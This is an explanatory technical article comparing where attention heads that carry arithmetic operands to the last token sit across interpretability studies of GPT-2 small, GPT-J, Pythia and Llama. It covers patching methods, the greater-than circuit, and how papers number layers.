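# Where attention heads move operands to the last token in language model arithmetic: layer positions compared across patching studies

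## What operand-moving heads do and how their depth is measured

An operand-moving head is a component of a transformer language model that copies information about a number in an arithmetic prompt to the prompt's last token, where the model predicts the answer. To complete "226 - 68 =" with 158 in a single step, a model has to bring information about both numbers to the equals sign at some point in its layers. Since 2023, researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies how trained networks compute their outputs, have located such heads in several models by altering the model's internal activity and measuring the effect on the answer. They report the locations as layer numbers, but the models have from 12 to 80 layers and the experiments measure different things, so layer 13 in one paper can't be compared directly with layer 15 in another.

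### The path of "226 - 68 =" through a model

The example comes from *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024), which examined how four language models answer short arithmetic prompts. A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are units from a fixed vocabulary. Llama3-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters and 32 layers, has a single token for every whole number below 1,000, so the prompt becomes four tokens: "226", "-", "68" and "=".

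The model turns each token into a vector, which the layers then update one after another. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running vector at each position the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the token's original vector plus the sum of everything earlier layers have added at that position, so what one layer writes stays available to all later ones unless something cancels it. After the final layer, the model multiplies the vector at "=" by an output matrix to get a score (a logit) for every token in the vocabulary. If the model answers correctly, "158" has the highest score.

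Each layer has two parts, attention and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention consists of many heads that work in parallel, 32 per layer in Llama3-8B, and it is the only part of the model that carries information from one token position to another. The output of a head at position *i* is

output*ᵢ* = W_O · Σ*ⱼ* A*ᵢⱼ* · W_V · x*ⱼ*

where x*ⱼ* is the residual stream at position *j*, A*ᵢⱼ* is the share of attention that position *i* gives to position *j*, and W_V and W_O are matrices fixed in training. The shares for one position add up to 1, and in a decoder-only model, the type that all these studies use, a position can attend only to itself and to earlier positions. Elhage and colleagues point out that the formula splits cleanly in two. The shares A determine where a head takes information from. The matrices W_V and W_O determine what it takes and in what form it writes the result. A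 head at "=" that puts nearly all its attention on "68" is therefore a good candidate for an operand-moving head, but the attention pattern alone leaves open whether the head copies the value 68 or only the fact that some number stands there.

Because "68" comes after "226" and "-", a model could in principle do the subtraction at that position and send the finished result to "=". Nikankin and colleagues tested this in Llama3-8B by cutting the earlier attention into the positions the main heads copy from. Performance did not change, so those heads carry single operands, not partial results.

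An MLP cannot move information between positions. It transforms the vector at one position and adds the result at the same position. Until some head has written an operand into the stream at "=", the MLPs there have little information beyond the equals sign, so they cannot produce 158. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) make the same point in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, where GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model, completes the end year of a war. The late MLPs favour years after the start year, but they cannot attend to the start year, so attention heads have to supply it. The depth at which the operands arrive is therefore the earliest at which the last token can contribute anything specific to a given sum.

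The architecture determines how soon an MLP can use an operand that a head has moved. In the Llama models, a layer's attention writes to the residual stream first, and the MLP in the same layer reads the updated stream. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, runs attention and the MLP in parallel, so both read the stream as the previous layer left it. *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models* (Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan, 2023) gives the equations for this parallel design. An operand that a head writes in layer 13 of GPT-J is therefore available to an MLP only from layer 14.

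### How researchers find the heads

The main tool is activation patching, which *PatchLens* (2026) describes as an experiment with two prompts and three forward passes, or runs of the model. For example, the clean prompt could be "226 - 68 =", with the answer 158, and the changed prompt "226 - 17 =", with the answer 209. The first two passes run the model on each prompt, and the experimenter stores the activations from the changed one. The third pass runs the clean prompt again, but replaces the output of one head at "=" with its stored output from the changed prompt. If probability moves from 158 toward 209, that head carries information about the second operand that later layers use. The experimenter repeats the third pass for every head, or for whole attention layers at a time.

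Patching can reveal only what differs between the two prompts, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. The pair above cannot reveal a head that carries 226, because 226 appears in both prompts. Nikankin and colleagues instead paired "226 - 68 =" with random prompts such as "21 + 17 =", in which both numbers and the operator may change. A strong effect then shows that a head is important but not what information it carries, which they inferred afterwards from where the head attends.

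The direction of the patch matters too. If the experimenter copies the clean output of the head that carries 226 into a run on "21 + 17 =", the answer will not become 158, because the other operand and the operator still come from the changed prompt. At most, the patch could push the model toward 226 + 17. But inserting a changed output into the clean run damages the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda compare such cases to an AND gate, which needs all its inputs, and here patching changed activations into a clean run finds more of the parts. When either of two heads can supply the same information, patching clean activations into a changed run finds more. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) adds that the metric and the method of changing the prompt can also lead to different conclusions. Most of the arithmetic studies use similar metrics, based on the relative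 change in the probabilities of the two competing answers (the indirect effect).

An ordinary patch affects everything downstream of the patched component. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced path patching, which isolates the effect along a chosen route. Hanna and colleagues, for instance, changed what the MLP in layer 10 of GPT-2 small contributes directly to the output scores, while layer 11 still received the original value. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to any set of routes through a network. In arithmetic, path patching is mainly used to distinguish heads that move operands from heads that write the answer. An operand-moving head should have a large total effect but a small direct one, because its contribution passes through later MLPs. *Language Models Use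 Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) used the ratio of these two effects as part of its test for such heads in GPT-J.

Ablation removes a component's information instead of replacing it with information from another prompt. The crude version sets the component's output to zero. Wang and colleagues found that this gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on the average output as a constant background, so they preferred to substitute the mean output over many prompts. If a head carries the second operand, its mean output still fits an arithmetic prompt but no longer distinguishes 68 from 17. A related intervention blocks attention from the last token to earlier tokens in a chosen layer. This tests whether the layer is needed to move operands, but doesn't identify which head moves them. Both methods can understate a component's role, because other components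 sometimes compensate. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which this compensation restored about 70% of the lost effect.

The logit lens multiplies the residual stream at an intermediate layer by the output matrix, as if no layers remained, without intervening in the model. If "158" comes out near the top, the answer is already present in a form that the output matrix can translate. Hanna and colleagues applied the lens to the outputs of single heads and found that the token these heads promoted most was the start year, which is direct evidence of what they carry. Showing that later layers use this information requires an intervention.

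### Four numbers that papers call "the layer"

For GPT-J, Stolfo and colleagues report strong attention effects at the last token in layers 11–18, with the maximum at layer 13. Kantamneni and Tegmark place the heads that move the operands mostly in layers 9–14 of the same model. These results need not conflict, because the first range measures the effects of whole attention layers, while the second gives the locations of individually selected heads. A peak, such as layer 13, is a different kind of quantity from either range.

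An invented model with 20 layers, counted from 0, shows how far apart the candidates can lie. Suppose that three experiments on prompts like "226 - 68 =" give these results, all in percent or percentage points:

| Layer | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in the probability of the right answer after patching this layer's attention output at "=" | 0 | 4 | 9 | 22 | 61 | 35 | 12 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
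| Accuracy with attention from "=" to the operands blocked from this layer onward | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 10 | 54 | 95 | 96 | 96 | 96 |
| Accuracy of reading the answer from the stream at "=" after this layer | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 12 | 30 | 55 | 78 | 93 |

The effect first appears at layer 6 and peaks at layer 9. Layer 10 is the last layer the model needs for transport, since accuracy stays at 95% when the block begins at layer 11 but drops to 54% when it begins at layer 10. The answer can be read out with more than 90% accuracy from layer 14. A paper could correctly report any of these four layers as the place where the model "handles" the operands.

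The three measures differ in how much they depend on the experimenter's choices. The first layer with an effect is the most sensitive. It moves from layer 6 to layer 7 with a threshold of 5 points, and to layer 8 with a threshold of 10. The peak needs no threshold, but it doesn't show how the effect is spread across layers, and if the two operands are moved in different layers, it marks only the layer with the stronger effect. The last needed layer depends on how much lost accuracy counts as a failure. In the invented model, layer 11 still has an effect of 12 points, but the model doesn't need it because "158" usually remains the top answer.

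The read-out layer shows where the answer becomes readable, so it sets only an upper limit on the layer at which the operands arrive. It also depends heavily on the reading method. Nikankin and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes the vector at a given layer as input, and could extract the answer accurately from layer 16 of Llama3-8B. In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) applied the logit lens to the same model and saw the right answer clearly among the top three tokens only around layer 24. Much of this eight-layer gap, a quarter of the model's depth, probably comes from the difference in methods, because a probe can learn to read the answer in whatever linear form it takes, while the logit lens works only once the answer matches the format of the output matrix.

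### Relative depth

To put models of different sizes on one scale, a layer index, counted from 0, converts into a share of the model:

relative depth = (layer index + 1) / number of layers

Because the formula adds 1 to the layer number, it gives the share of the model completed once that layer has written its output, and the final layer always has a depth of 1.00. Layer 15 of a 32-layer model has a depth of (15 + 1) / 32 = 0.50. In the invented 20-layer model, the four candidates have depths of 0.35, 0.50, 0.55 and 0.75. A comparison that took the first effect from one paper and the read-out layer from another could therefore show a difference of 0.40 between two identical models.

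The formula assumes that layer numbering starts at 0, but papers vary. Mamidanna and colleagues state in a footnote that they count layers and heads from 0 but tokens from 1. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also start at 0, so their head 1.5, which could also be written L1H5, is in the second layer. Stolfo and colleagues number the layers from 1 in their equations, but may have labelled them differently in their results. Their peak at layer 13 of GPT-J is at a relative depth of 0.50 if the count starts at 0 and 0.46 if it starts at 1.

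Some papers give enough detail to work out how they number layers. Nikankin and colleagues give the range of answer-writing layers in Llama3-8B, a 32-layer model, as 16 to 32. This must mean indices 16 to 31, counting from 0 and excluding the end point. They select 200 neurons per layer for a total of 3,200, so the range contains 16 layers, whereas 16 to 32 inclusive would contain 17. They also call the first MLP "MLP0", which fits counting from 0.

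Counts and indices are just as easy to confuse. Mamidanna and colleagues keep the tokens of Llama-3-8B from exchanging information for the first 15 layers, which are layers 0 to 14, so exchange can first happen in layer 15. But in one place they write of 14 such layers. "The residual stream at layer 16" is similarly ambiguous, since it may mean the vector that enters the layer or the one that leaves it.

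Misnumbering a layer by one changes its relative depth by 0.08 in a 12-layer model such as GPT-2 small, 0.03 in a 32-layer model and 0.01 in an 80-layer model such as Llama3-70B. Because the change is larger in smaller models, the same error across a handful of models could look like a real trend with model size.

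## GPT-2 small: the heads that carry a start year

GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. It is weak at mathematics, so Hanna and colleagues gave it a task with one operand and many right answers. After "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", any two-digit number above 32 completes a possible end year. The operand, 32, has to reach the last token, "17".

### The task and its score

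Hanna and colleagues made every prompt by filling that template with one of 120 nouns that can have a duration, such as "siege" or "pilgrimage", and a start year between 1000 and 1899. GPT-2's tokenizer splits an uncommon year such as 1732 into "17" and "32" but keeps a common one such as 1700 whole. They excluded the years kept whole, because training on "1700" only as a single token does not teach a model to predict "00" after "17". They also dropped the first and last remaining year of each century, so that every prompt has at least one right and one wrong answer. This left 768 start years.

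If YY stands for the last two digits of the start year, the main score is

probability difference = (total probability of end years > YY) − (total probability of end years ≤ YY)

The score runs from −100% to 100%, and GPT-2 small reached 81.7% on 10,000 prompts. A model that always answered 99 would get 100% without reading the start year, so the researchers also measured how much more probability the model gives to the year just after YY than to the year just before it. This difference, called cutoff sharpness, was 6.0%, so the output does depend on the start year. Most of the probability falls on the 15 to 20 years after YY.

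For patching, each prompt has a partner in which "01" replaces the last two digits of the start year, as in "The war lasted from the year 1701 to the year 17". The two prompts differ in one token, so any effect of a patch must come from information about the start year. If the original start year is 1732, a patched component that normally carries 32 carries 01 instead, and later layers favour everything above 01, including the wrong answers from 02 to 32. The signal is weak for early start years because the patch affects few wrong answers. With 1703, for example, these are only 02 and 03.

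### From the output back to the heads

The output scores depend on the sum of what the 144 heads and 12 MLPs write at the last token, so Hanna and colleagues could start by patching the direct path from each of these 156 components to the output, one at a time. They used a smaller set of 490 prompts for this. MLPs 8 to 11 and one head, L9H1 (a9.h1 in the paper's notation), had the largest effects. The researchers then looked for the components that feed these MLPs, starting with MLP 11 and working backwards.

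| Receiver | Components it relies on most |
|---|---|
| Output scores | MLPs 8, 9, 10 and 11; L9H1 |
| MLP 11 | MLPs 8, 9 and 10 |
| MLP 10 | MLPs 8 and 9 |
| MLP 9 | MLP 8; L9H1 |
| MLP 8 | L8H11, L8H8, L7H10, L6H9, L5H5 and L5H1 |

At each step they patched every route by which the receiver can affect the answer. MLP 10, for instance, affects the output both directly and through MLP 11, so testing its inputs requires patching both routes. In GPT-2, each layer's MLP reads the output of that layer's attention heads, so L9H1 can supply MLP 9, and L8H11 and L8H8 can supply MLP 8.

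The choice of these seven heads rests on heatmaps of the effects, with no stated numerical threshold, so a stricter or looser reader might have chosen fewer or more. L9H1 only partly fits the usual profile of an operand-moving head, since it has a clear direct effect on the output as well as an indirect one through MLP 9. Many of the other heads also affect the output directly, though more weakly than the MLPs do, and the circuit includes these connections.

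Two figure captions in the paper label the plotted attention patterns and outputs as those of L7H11 and L8H10, while the main text lists L7H10 and L8H11. The main text is almost certainly right, because two other figures show L7H10 and an appendix describes L7H11 as a head outside the original circuit. The conference poster by Hanna and colleagues also has L7H10 and L8H11, so the captions probably swap the numbers 10 and 11. The poster adds an eighth head, L6H1. According to the paper's appendix, GPT-2 small uses L6H1 and L7H11 as additional heads for a different prompt, a rising series of years.

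### Evidence that the heads carry the year

The heads in the circuit attend from the last token to the start-year token. Under the logit lens, their outputs most strongly promote the last two digits of the start year, such as 32 for 1732 and 33 for 1733. Those digits are a wrong answer to the prompt, which suggests that the heads pass the start year to the later MLPs rather than only helping to write the answer.

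Hanna and colleagues also tested separately how the heads distribute attention and what they copy. A head computes its attention shares from vectors called queries and keys, and it copies from vectors called values. Taking the queries and keys from the "01" prompts reduced the circuit's performance by 15%, because attention to the start-year position varies somewhat with the year and is rather low for "01". Taking the values from those prompts made the circuit stop working altogether, because the values carry the year itself. The values depend mainly on MLPs 0 to 3 and three heads in layer 0, so the early layers prepare the year at its own position before heads in layers 5 to 9 copy it to the end of the prompt.

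The form in which the year arrives is less clear. The researchers used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The outputs of L7H10 line up in order of start year along these directions, while those of L7H8, a head outside the circuit, do not. But removing these directions hardly changed the model's performance. Erasing all the year information that a linear method could extract from the heads' outputs lowered the score only from 81.7% to 64.7%. Either the heads also pass on the year in a form that these methods miss, or other components partly make up for the loss.

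### Tests of the whole circuit

To test the whole circuit, Hanna and colleagues gave GPT-2 small the true prompt only along the circuit's routes and the "01" prompt everywhere else. The score was 72.7%, which they report as 89.5% of the original 81.7%, although the ratio is 89.0%. Cutoff sharpness rose from 6% to 8%. When they extended the circuit back to the input tokens, so that the heads' keys and values also had to come from a few early components, the score was still 71.5%.

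In the reverse test, the circuit received the "01" prompt and the rest of the model received the true one. The score fell to −36.6%. A model that uses 1701 as the start year should score below zero, because it favours the years just after 01, which are wrong for most start years. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (O'Neill and Bui, 2024) reports a score of −40.3% on 100 similar prompts when every head carried information from the "01" prompt. The two scores are close, so the true start year has almost no influence on the answer outside the circuit.

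Both tests treat the heads as a group, so they cannot show that each of the seven is needed. But Hanna and colleagues also tested other circuits of similar size and location. Circuits that shared no heads or no MLPs with the original performed very poorly. Once a circuit had a complete path from the input through a head and an MLP to the output, each additional component it shared with the original improved its score.

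### Later searches for the same circuit

Greater-than has since become a standard test for programs that search for circuits automatically. The first was ACDC, by Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. It works from the output towards the input, replaces the activation on one connection at a time with its value from a changed prompt, and deletes the connection if the output barely changes. One run kept 68 of the roughly 32,000 connections in GPT-2 small. All 68 belong to the circuit found by hand, and the run recovered all five of that circuit's component types.

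This agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks, because ACDC's results depend heavily on its settings. Conmy and colleagues scored how well ACDC separates the manual circuit's connections from all others over a range of thresholds, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. ACDC scored 0.853 when it tracked the model's full output distribution, but only 0.461 when it tracked the probability difference, which the successful run used.

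Other work gives a better idea of how complete the list of heads is. In *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition*, Hsu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) used the poster's eight heads as their reference circuit. They kept these heads and all the MLPs, and replaced every other head's output with an average. GPT-2 small then scored 76.8%, against 81.7% for the full model. It scored 72.7% in the original test, which also replaced the true input to most of the MLPs. About half of the nine points lost in the original test therefore seem to come from heads outside the list and half from MLPs. This estimate is rough because the two tests use different replacement data and differ by one head.

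The 29 heads that O'Neill and Bui found reach 76.5% on their prompts, compared with 77.0% for the full model and 71.3% for the manual circuit, which they count as nine heads. Several of the added heads are in layers 10 and 11. If these heads also moved the start year, transport would continue to the end of the model. However, O'Neill and Bui broke down each head's output into recurring features and picked heads with features that appear only when the task is present, rather than picking heads by their causal effect. They also ignored the MLPs, and they suggest that the late heads may only seem to do work that the MLPs do. In the path patching, no head from layer 10 or 11 stood out as a source for MLP 10, MLP 11 or the output. There is thus little reason to extend the range of operand-moving heads beyond layer 9.

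*Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) separately checked the manual circuit's individual connections. Its method traces credit for the output back through the contributing components to the input, using a single run of the model and no patching. On 100 greater-than prompts, L9H1 ranked near the top of the inputs to MLP 9. The six heads that feed MLP 8 did well as a group, but their individual ranks varied widely, with L5H5 second among 60 candidates and L8H8 only 31st. These comparisons exclude components in layer 0, which receive high credit on almost any prompt. A large contribution also does not necessarily mean a large causal effect, so L8H8's low rank is a reason for caution about that head but does not justify removing it.

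Attribution patching speeds up the search by using gradients to estimate the effects of many patches at once, but it makes more mistakes about individual heads. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) compares the top five greater-than heads that this method picks in GPT-2 with the top five from activation patching. The overlap is 70.1%, or 83.2% with the paper's correction, so without the correction one or two heads in five would typically be wrong. All these searches examine heads and their connections, whereas Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* traces the task through the learned features of a transcoder.

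### Depth of the heads

The paper numbers GPT-2 small's layers from 0 to 11, so the head labels convert directly to layer positions. The ranks are from Chen and colleagues, without the layer-0 components.

| Head | MLP it mainly feeds | Relative depth | Rank among that MLP's inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| L5H1 | 8 | 0.50 | 18 of 60 |
| L5H5 | 8 | 0.50 | 2 of 60 |
| L6H9 | 8 | 0.58 | 10 of 60 |
| L7H10 | 8 | 0.67 | 7 of 60 |
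| L8H8 | 8 | 0.75 | 31 of 60 |
| L8H11 | 8 | 0.75 | 17 of 60 |
| L9H1 | 9 | 0.83 | 3.5 of 55 |

The heads span relative depths from 0.50 (L5H5) to 0.83 (L9H1). Removing the two lowest-ranked heads, L8H8 and L5H1, would not change this range, nor would adding L6H1 from the poster, at 0.58. The range covers only selected heads, and Hanna and colleagues did not measure the effect of whole attention layers, so GPT-2 small has no peak to compare with layer 13 of GPT-J.

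GPT-2 small starts to process the start year before all seven heads have copied it to the last token, but it may not start comparing years until they have. L9H1 writes the start year there in layer 9, after MLP 8 has processed the copies from the other six heads. Under the logit lens, MLP 8 promotes the start year and shows no preference for larger numbers. Its influence is also mostly indirect, since patching its direct route to the output reduces performance by 14%, while patching its routes through later MLPs reduces it by 39%. The preference for years above YY first becomes visible in the output of MLP 9, which can read L9H1's output.

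These depths are also specific to a kind of prompt. With the wording "started in the year 17YY and ended in the year 17", the same circuit alone recovers 98.8% of performance. For the rising series of years it recovers only 67.8%, or 90.3% once Hanna and colleagues add MLP 7 and the two extra heads, both inside the range. GPT-2 small also uses the circuit for "ended in the year 17YY and started in the year 17", where it wrongly favours later years. But for "17YY is smaller than 17", where a larger number is correct, it relies on different heads and MLPs and repeats YY.

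The greater-than heads move only the start year, and an imprecise copy may often be good enough because a range of answers is acceptable. An arithmetic prompt such as "226 - 68 =" requires two numbers and the operator at the last token, and only 158 is correct. Results from one 12-layer model also can't show whether heads in a deeper model would sit at the same relative depth, for number comparison or for arithmetic.

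## GPT-J and Pythia: attention layers that carry operands

GPT-J answers questions such as "What is 226 minus 68?" correctly often enough for researchers to trace both numbers to the last token. Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023) did this in GPT-J and Pythia 2.8B, an open model with 32 layers, in *Understanding Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models using Causal Mediation Analysis*. They later expanded the paper into *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, which adds LLaMA 7B, a Meta model with 32 layers, and Goat, a version of LLaMA 7B trained further on arithmetic.

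### Patching whole layers

Stolfo and colleagues wrote six templates for each of the four basic operations, from "Q: How much is 226 minus 68? A:" to the bare "226 - 68 =". The last token is therefore "=", ":" or "is", depending on the template. With two solved examples of the same operation before each question, GPT-J gets 67.8% of the answers right, ranging from 40.8% for division to 82.8% for multiplication. The answers are whole numbers from 1 to 300, each a single token for GPT-J.

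For each template, the researchers drew 50 pairs of questions with the same wording and operation but different operands, for a total of 1,200 pairs. "226 - 68 =" might be paired with "240 - 31 =". In each patching run on the first question, they replaced the output of one layer's attention or one MLP at one token position with its output from the second question. They patched all of a layer's attention heads together, which in GPT-J means 16 heads.

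The indirect effect (IE) measures what each patch does to the two answers. If r is the right answer to the first question and r′ the right answer to the second, and P and P* are the model's probabilities before and after the patch, then

IE = ½ · [ (P*(r′) − P(r′)) / P(r′) + (P(r) − P*(r)) / P*(r) ]

Suppose GPT-J gives 158 a probability of 0.40 and 209 a probability of 0.02, and patching one attention block changes these to 0.32 and 0.05. The first fraction is 0.03 / 0.02 = 1.5 and the second is 0.08 / 0.32 = 0.25, so the indirect effect is their average, 0.875. The patch made 209 more likely by a factor of 2.5 and 158 less likely by a factor of 1.25, and the indirect effect is also the average of these two factors, minus 1.

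The measure has no upper limit, and it depends heavily on how unlikely r′ was at the start. If 209 had started at 0.001 and still reached 0.05, the indirect effect would be almost 25. The measure is therefore useful for ranking the layers of one model, but a higher value in another model does not necessarily mean that more information moves there. Stolfo and colleagues repeated the GPT-J measurement with differences in log probability, which are less sensitive to small starting values, and the same parts of the model stood out.

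### Where the effects lie in GPT-J

Early MLPs had a strong effect at the operand tokens. At the last token, attention had a strong effect in layers 11–18, peaking at layer 13, and the MLPs' effect peaked at layers 19 and 20. This order suggests that early layers prepare each number at its own position, middle-layer attention copies the numbers to the last token, and later MLPs there compute the answer.

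The first version of the paper puts the MLP peak at layers 20–21 and another range of MLPs, described below, at layers 15–18. The expanded version puts them at 19–20 and 14–17. Every number drops by one, so Stolfo and colleagues most likely switched from counting layers from 1 to counting them from 0. That would put the attention peak in the fourteenth of GPT-J's 28 layers, at a relative depth of 0.50 rather than 0.46.

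The peak doesn't show whether 226 and 68 reach the last token in the same layer, because every pair changes both operands. Pairs that change only one number could separate them. Patching one layer also doesn't stop the others from copying the original numbers. When layer 13 supplies 240 and 31, the neighbouring layers still attend to 226 and 68, so the last token receives a mixture. If several layers move the operands, each may show only a modest effect, even if the model would fail without all of them. Mamidanna and colleagues later tested this differently, by restricting transfer to a few layers and checking whether the model could still answer.

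Attention also brings the operator to the last token. When Stolfo and colleagues kept both numbers and changed the word for the operation, such as "plus" to "minus", they again found strong effects in early MLPs at earlier tokens, and in early-to-middle attention and middle-to-late MLPs at the last token.

### Pairs with the same answer

The heads behind a strong attention effect in layer 13 could be moving operands, but some could instead be copying a result, or part of one, that the model has already computed at an earlier token. To distinguish these cases, Stolfo and colleagues used pairs of problems with different operands but the same answer, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. If a component holds the result, swapping its output between runs should change little, because the result is 32 in both. If it holds an operand, the swap might replace 25 with 14, which would change the sum to 21.

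In GPT-J, attention had much the same pattern of effects across layers whether the two prompts had the same answer or different ones, apart from a relatively larger effect in layers 1 and 2 when the answers differed. This is expected if attention carries operands. The later MLPs at the last token accounted for 40.2% of the total MLP effect across all layers and positions when the answers differed, but 4.4% when they were the same. In Pythia 2.8B, this share fell from 43.2% to 5.8%. The output of these MLPs seems to depend mainly on the result and much less on the operands.

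The formula may exaggerate the fall. The first version of the paper applies it unchanged to same-answer pairs, where r and r′ are the same number and it reduces to

IE = (P(r) − P*(r))² / (2 · P(r) · P*(r))

The square shrinks weak effects much more than strong ones. If a patch lowers the probability of 32 from 0.50 to 0.40, the indirect effect is 0.025, a fifth of what the same drop would contribute in a pair with different answers. If the probability drops only to 0.49, the effect is about a fiftieth of what that smaller drop would contribute in such a pair. This alone could cause late MLPs with weak effects to lose most of their share to the early MLPs at the operand tokens.

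But Stolfo and colleagues also counted how often a patch changed GPT-J's actual answer, a measure that doesn't depend on the formula. In pairs of problems with the same answer, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18, patches to the last-token MLPs in layers 14–17, especially 14 and 15, were the most likely to turn a right answer into a wrong one. Patches to MLPs 19 and 20 were the most likely to turn a wrong answer into a right one. For example, if GPT-J gets 25 + 7 wrong but 14 + 18 right, patching in a late MLP's activation from the second run can bring over the correct 32. So the MLPs in layers 14–17 still seem to be working with particular operands, while those in layers 19 and 20 write information about the result.

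### Parallel attention

These MLP layers fit well with the attention peak at layer 13 once one takes GPT-J's parallel design into account. In GPT-J and Pythia, each layer updates the residual stream h at the last token, T, as follows:

h_T⁽ˡ⁾ = h_T⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾ + a⁽ˡ⁾ + m⁽ˡ⁾

a⁽ˡ⁾ = attention⁽ˡ⁾(h₁⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾, …, h_T⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾)

m⁽ˡ⁾ = MLP⁽ˡ⁾(h_T⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾)

In a sequential model such as Llama, the MLP in layer *l* computes MLP⁽ˡ⁾(h_T⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾ + a⁽ˡ⁾), where a⁽ˡ⁾ is the attention output of the same layer. In GPT-J and Pythia, the MLP's input doesn't include a⁽ˡ⁾, so an operand that attention moves in layer *n* first reaches an MLP in layer *n* + 1.

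If an operand arrives in layer 13 of GPT-J, MLPs 14 to 18 can all process it before the MLP effect peaks at layer 19. The same-answer patches also begin to turn right answers wrong at MLP 14. An operand that arrives in layer 18, the last layer with a strong attention effect, can still reach MLP 19.

The equations in two later papers on GPT-J leave out this delay. Kantamneni and Tegmark give one general equation for GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, in which the MLP reads the same layer's attention output. *Interpreting Arithmetic Mechanism in Large Language Models through Comparative Neuron Analysis* (Yu and Ananiadou, 2024) uses a similar equation and also applies its method to GPT-J. Both papers' measurements are unaffected because they come from interventions on the real model, but a reader who relied on the equations would place the first use of an operand one layer too early.

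Parallel attention also matters for comparisons with Llama. When heads in the two models write an operand at the same relative depth, the first MLP that can use it comes one layer later in GPT-J, a difference of 0.04 of the model's depth.

### From layers to heads in GPT-J

Patching a whole attention block can't show whether one head or all 16 are responsible for its effect. Nikankin and colleagues patched single heads in GPT-J and in Pythia-6.9B, which has 32 layers. In both models, a small number of heads carry information about the operands and the operator to the last token, and all the MLP layers take part in the calculation. The researchers used prompts without solved examples, so the examples in the 2023 study don't cause this reliance on attention.

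The lack of examples in the prompts lowers accuracy. With operands up to 300, GPT-J gets only 23% of additions and 9% of subtractions right, and Pythia-6.9B gets 30% and 4%. Nikankin and colleagues searched for heads using only prompts that the models answered correctly, so their subtraction maps describe a small and possibly unusual minority of cases. They present the effects of individual heads in the two models as heatmaps, and don't list the heads by name as they do for Llama3-8B. They report that a linear probe can read the answer from layer 17 in GPT-J and layer 14 in Pythia-6.9B, which sets a rough upper limit on the layer where the operands arrive.

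The layers for GPT-J come from Kantamneni and Tegmark, who tested the model on all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99. Instructed to output only a number, GPT-J answered 80.5% correctly. They then patched each of its 448 attention heads at the last token and ranked the heads by total effect. Patching the top 17 heads together had 80% of the effect of patching all 448, and patching the top 20 had 83.9%.

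To find out what these 20 heads carry, Kantamneni and Tegmark used their finding that GPT-J represents a number as a kind of helix. One coordinate grows with the number, and eight others give its position on four circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. The units digit, for instance, determines the position on the circle with period 10. For an addition a + b, they fitted each head's output with the helices for a, b and a + b, and patched in the fitted version in place of the real output. They then scored each head as a carrier of operands:

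score = (1 − direct effect / total effect) × (effect recovered with the helices for a and b / effect recovered with the helices for a, b and a + b)

The first factor is high if the head works through later components rather than writing directly to the output. The second is high if the operands explain the head's effect without help from their sum. A head with a tenth of its effect going directly to the output, and nine tenths of its recoverable effect explained by a and b, would score 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The method sorted the 20 heads as follows:

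| What the head writes | Number of heads | Layers | Where it attends from the last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | 11 | 9–14, with one head each in 16 and 18 | The two operands |
| a, b and a + b | 4 | 15–18 | The operands and the last token |
| a + b | 5 | 24–26, with one head in 19 | The last token |

The 11 heads in the first row are the best candidates for operand-moving heads in GPT-J. Kantamneni and Tegmark traced the output of one of them, L14H13, to each later component separately and found that it mainly affects MLPs. The five heads in the last row mostly read what earlier MLPs have written at the last token, so they can have a strong effect there without moving anything from another position.

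Kantamneni and Tegmark wanted as few mixed heads as possible, and settled on four because that was enough to keep almost 80% of the 20 heads' effect when each head could write only what its group allows. With no mixed heads, the 20 heads still kept 70% of their effect. Some of the heads in layers 15–18 might therefore have counted as operand-moving heads under a slightly different sorting rule. The appendix also places all the operand heads before layer 18, but the main text puts one in layer 18.

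This division helps explain why the 2023 study found strong attention effects over a different range, layers 11–18. The early part of that range contains most of the operand heads. The later part contains the four mixed heads and two more operand heads, and block patching cannot separate the effects of the two types. Layers 9 and 10 may fall outside the range because their operand heads are too weak to give the whole block a strong effect. The experiments also differ in that Kantamneni and Tegmark tested only addition, whereas Stolfo and colleagues averaged over four operations.

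The MLP results of the two studies agree more closely. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that MLPs 14–18 mostly read the operands and build up the sum, while MLPs 19–27 mostly read the sum and write the answer. Stolfo and colleagues' counts of changed answers suggest the same boundary. Kantamneni and Tegmark number the layers from 0, since MLP 27 is the last of 28, so the agreement is further evidence that the expanded 2023 paper also numbers them from 0.

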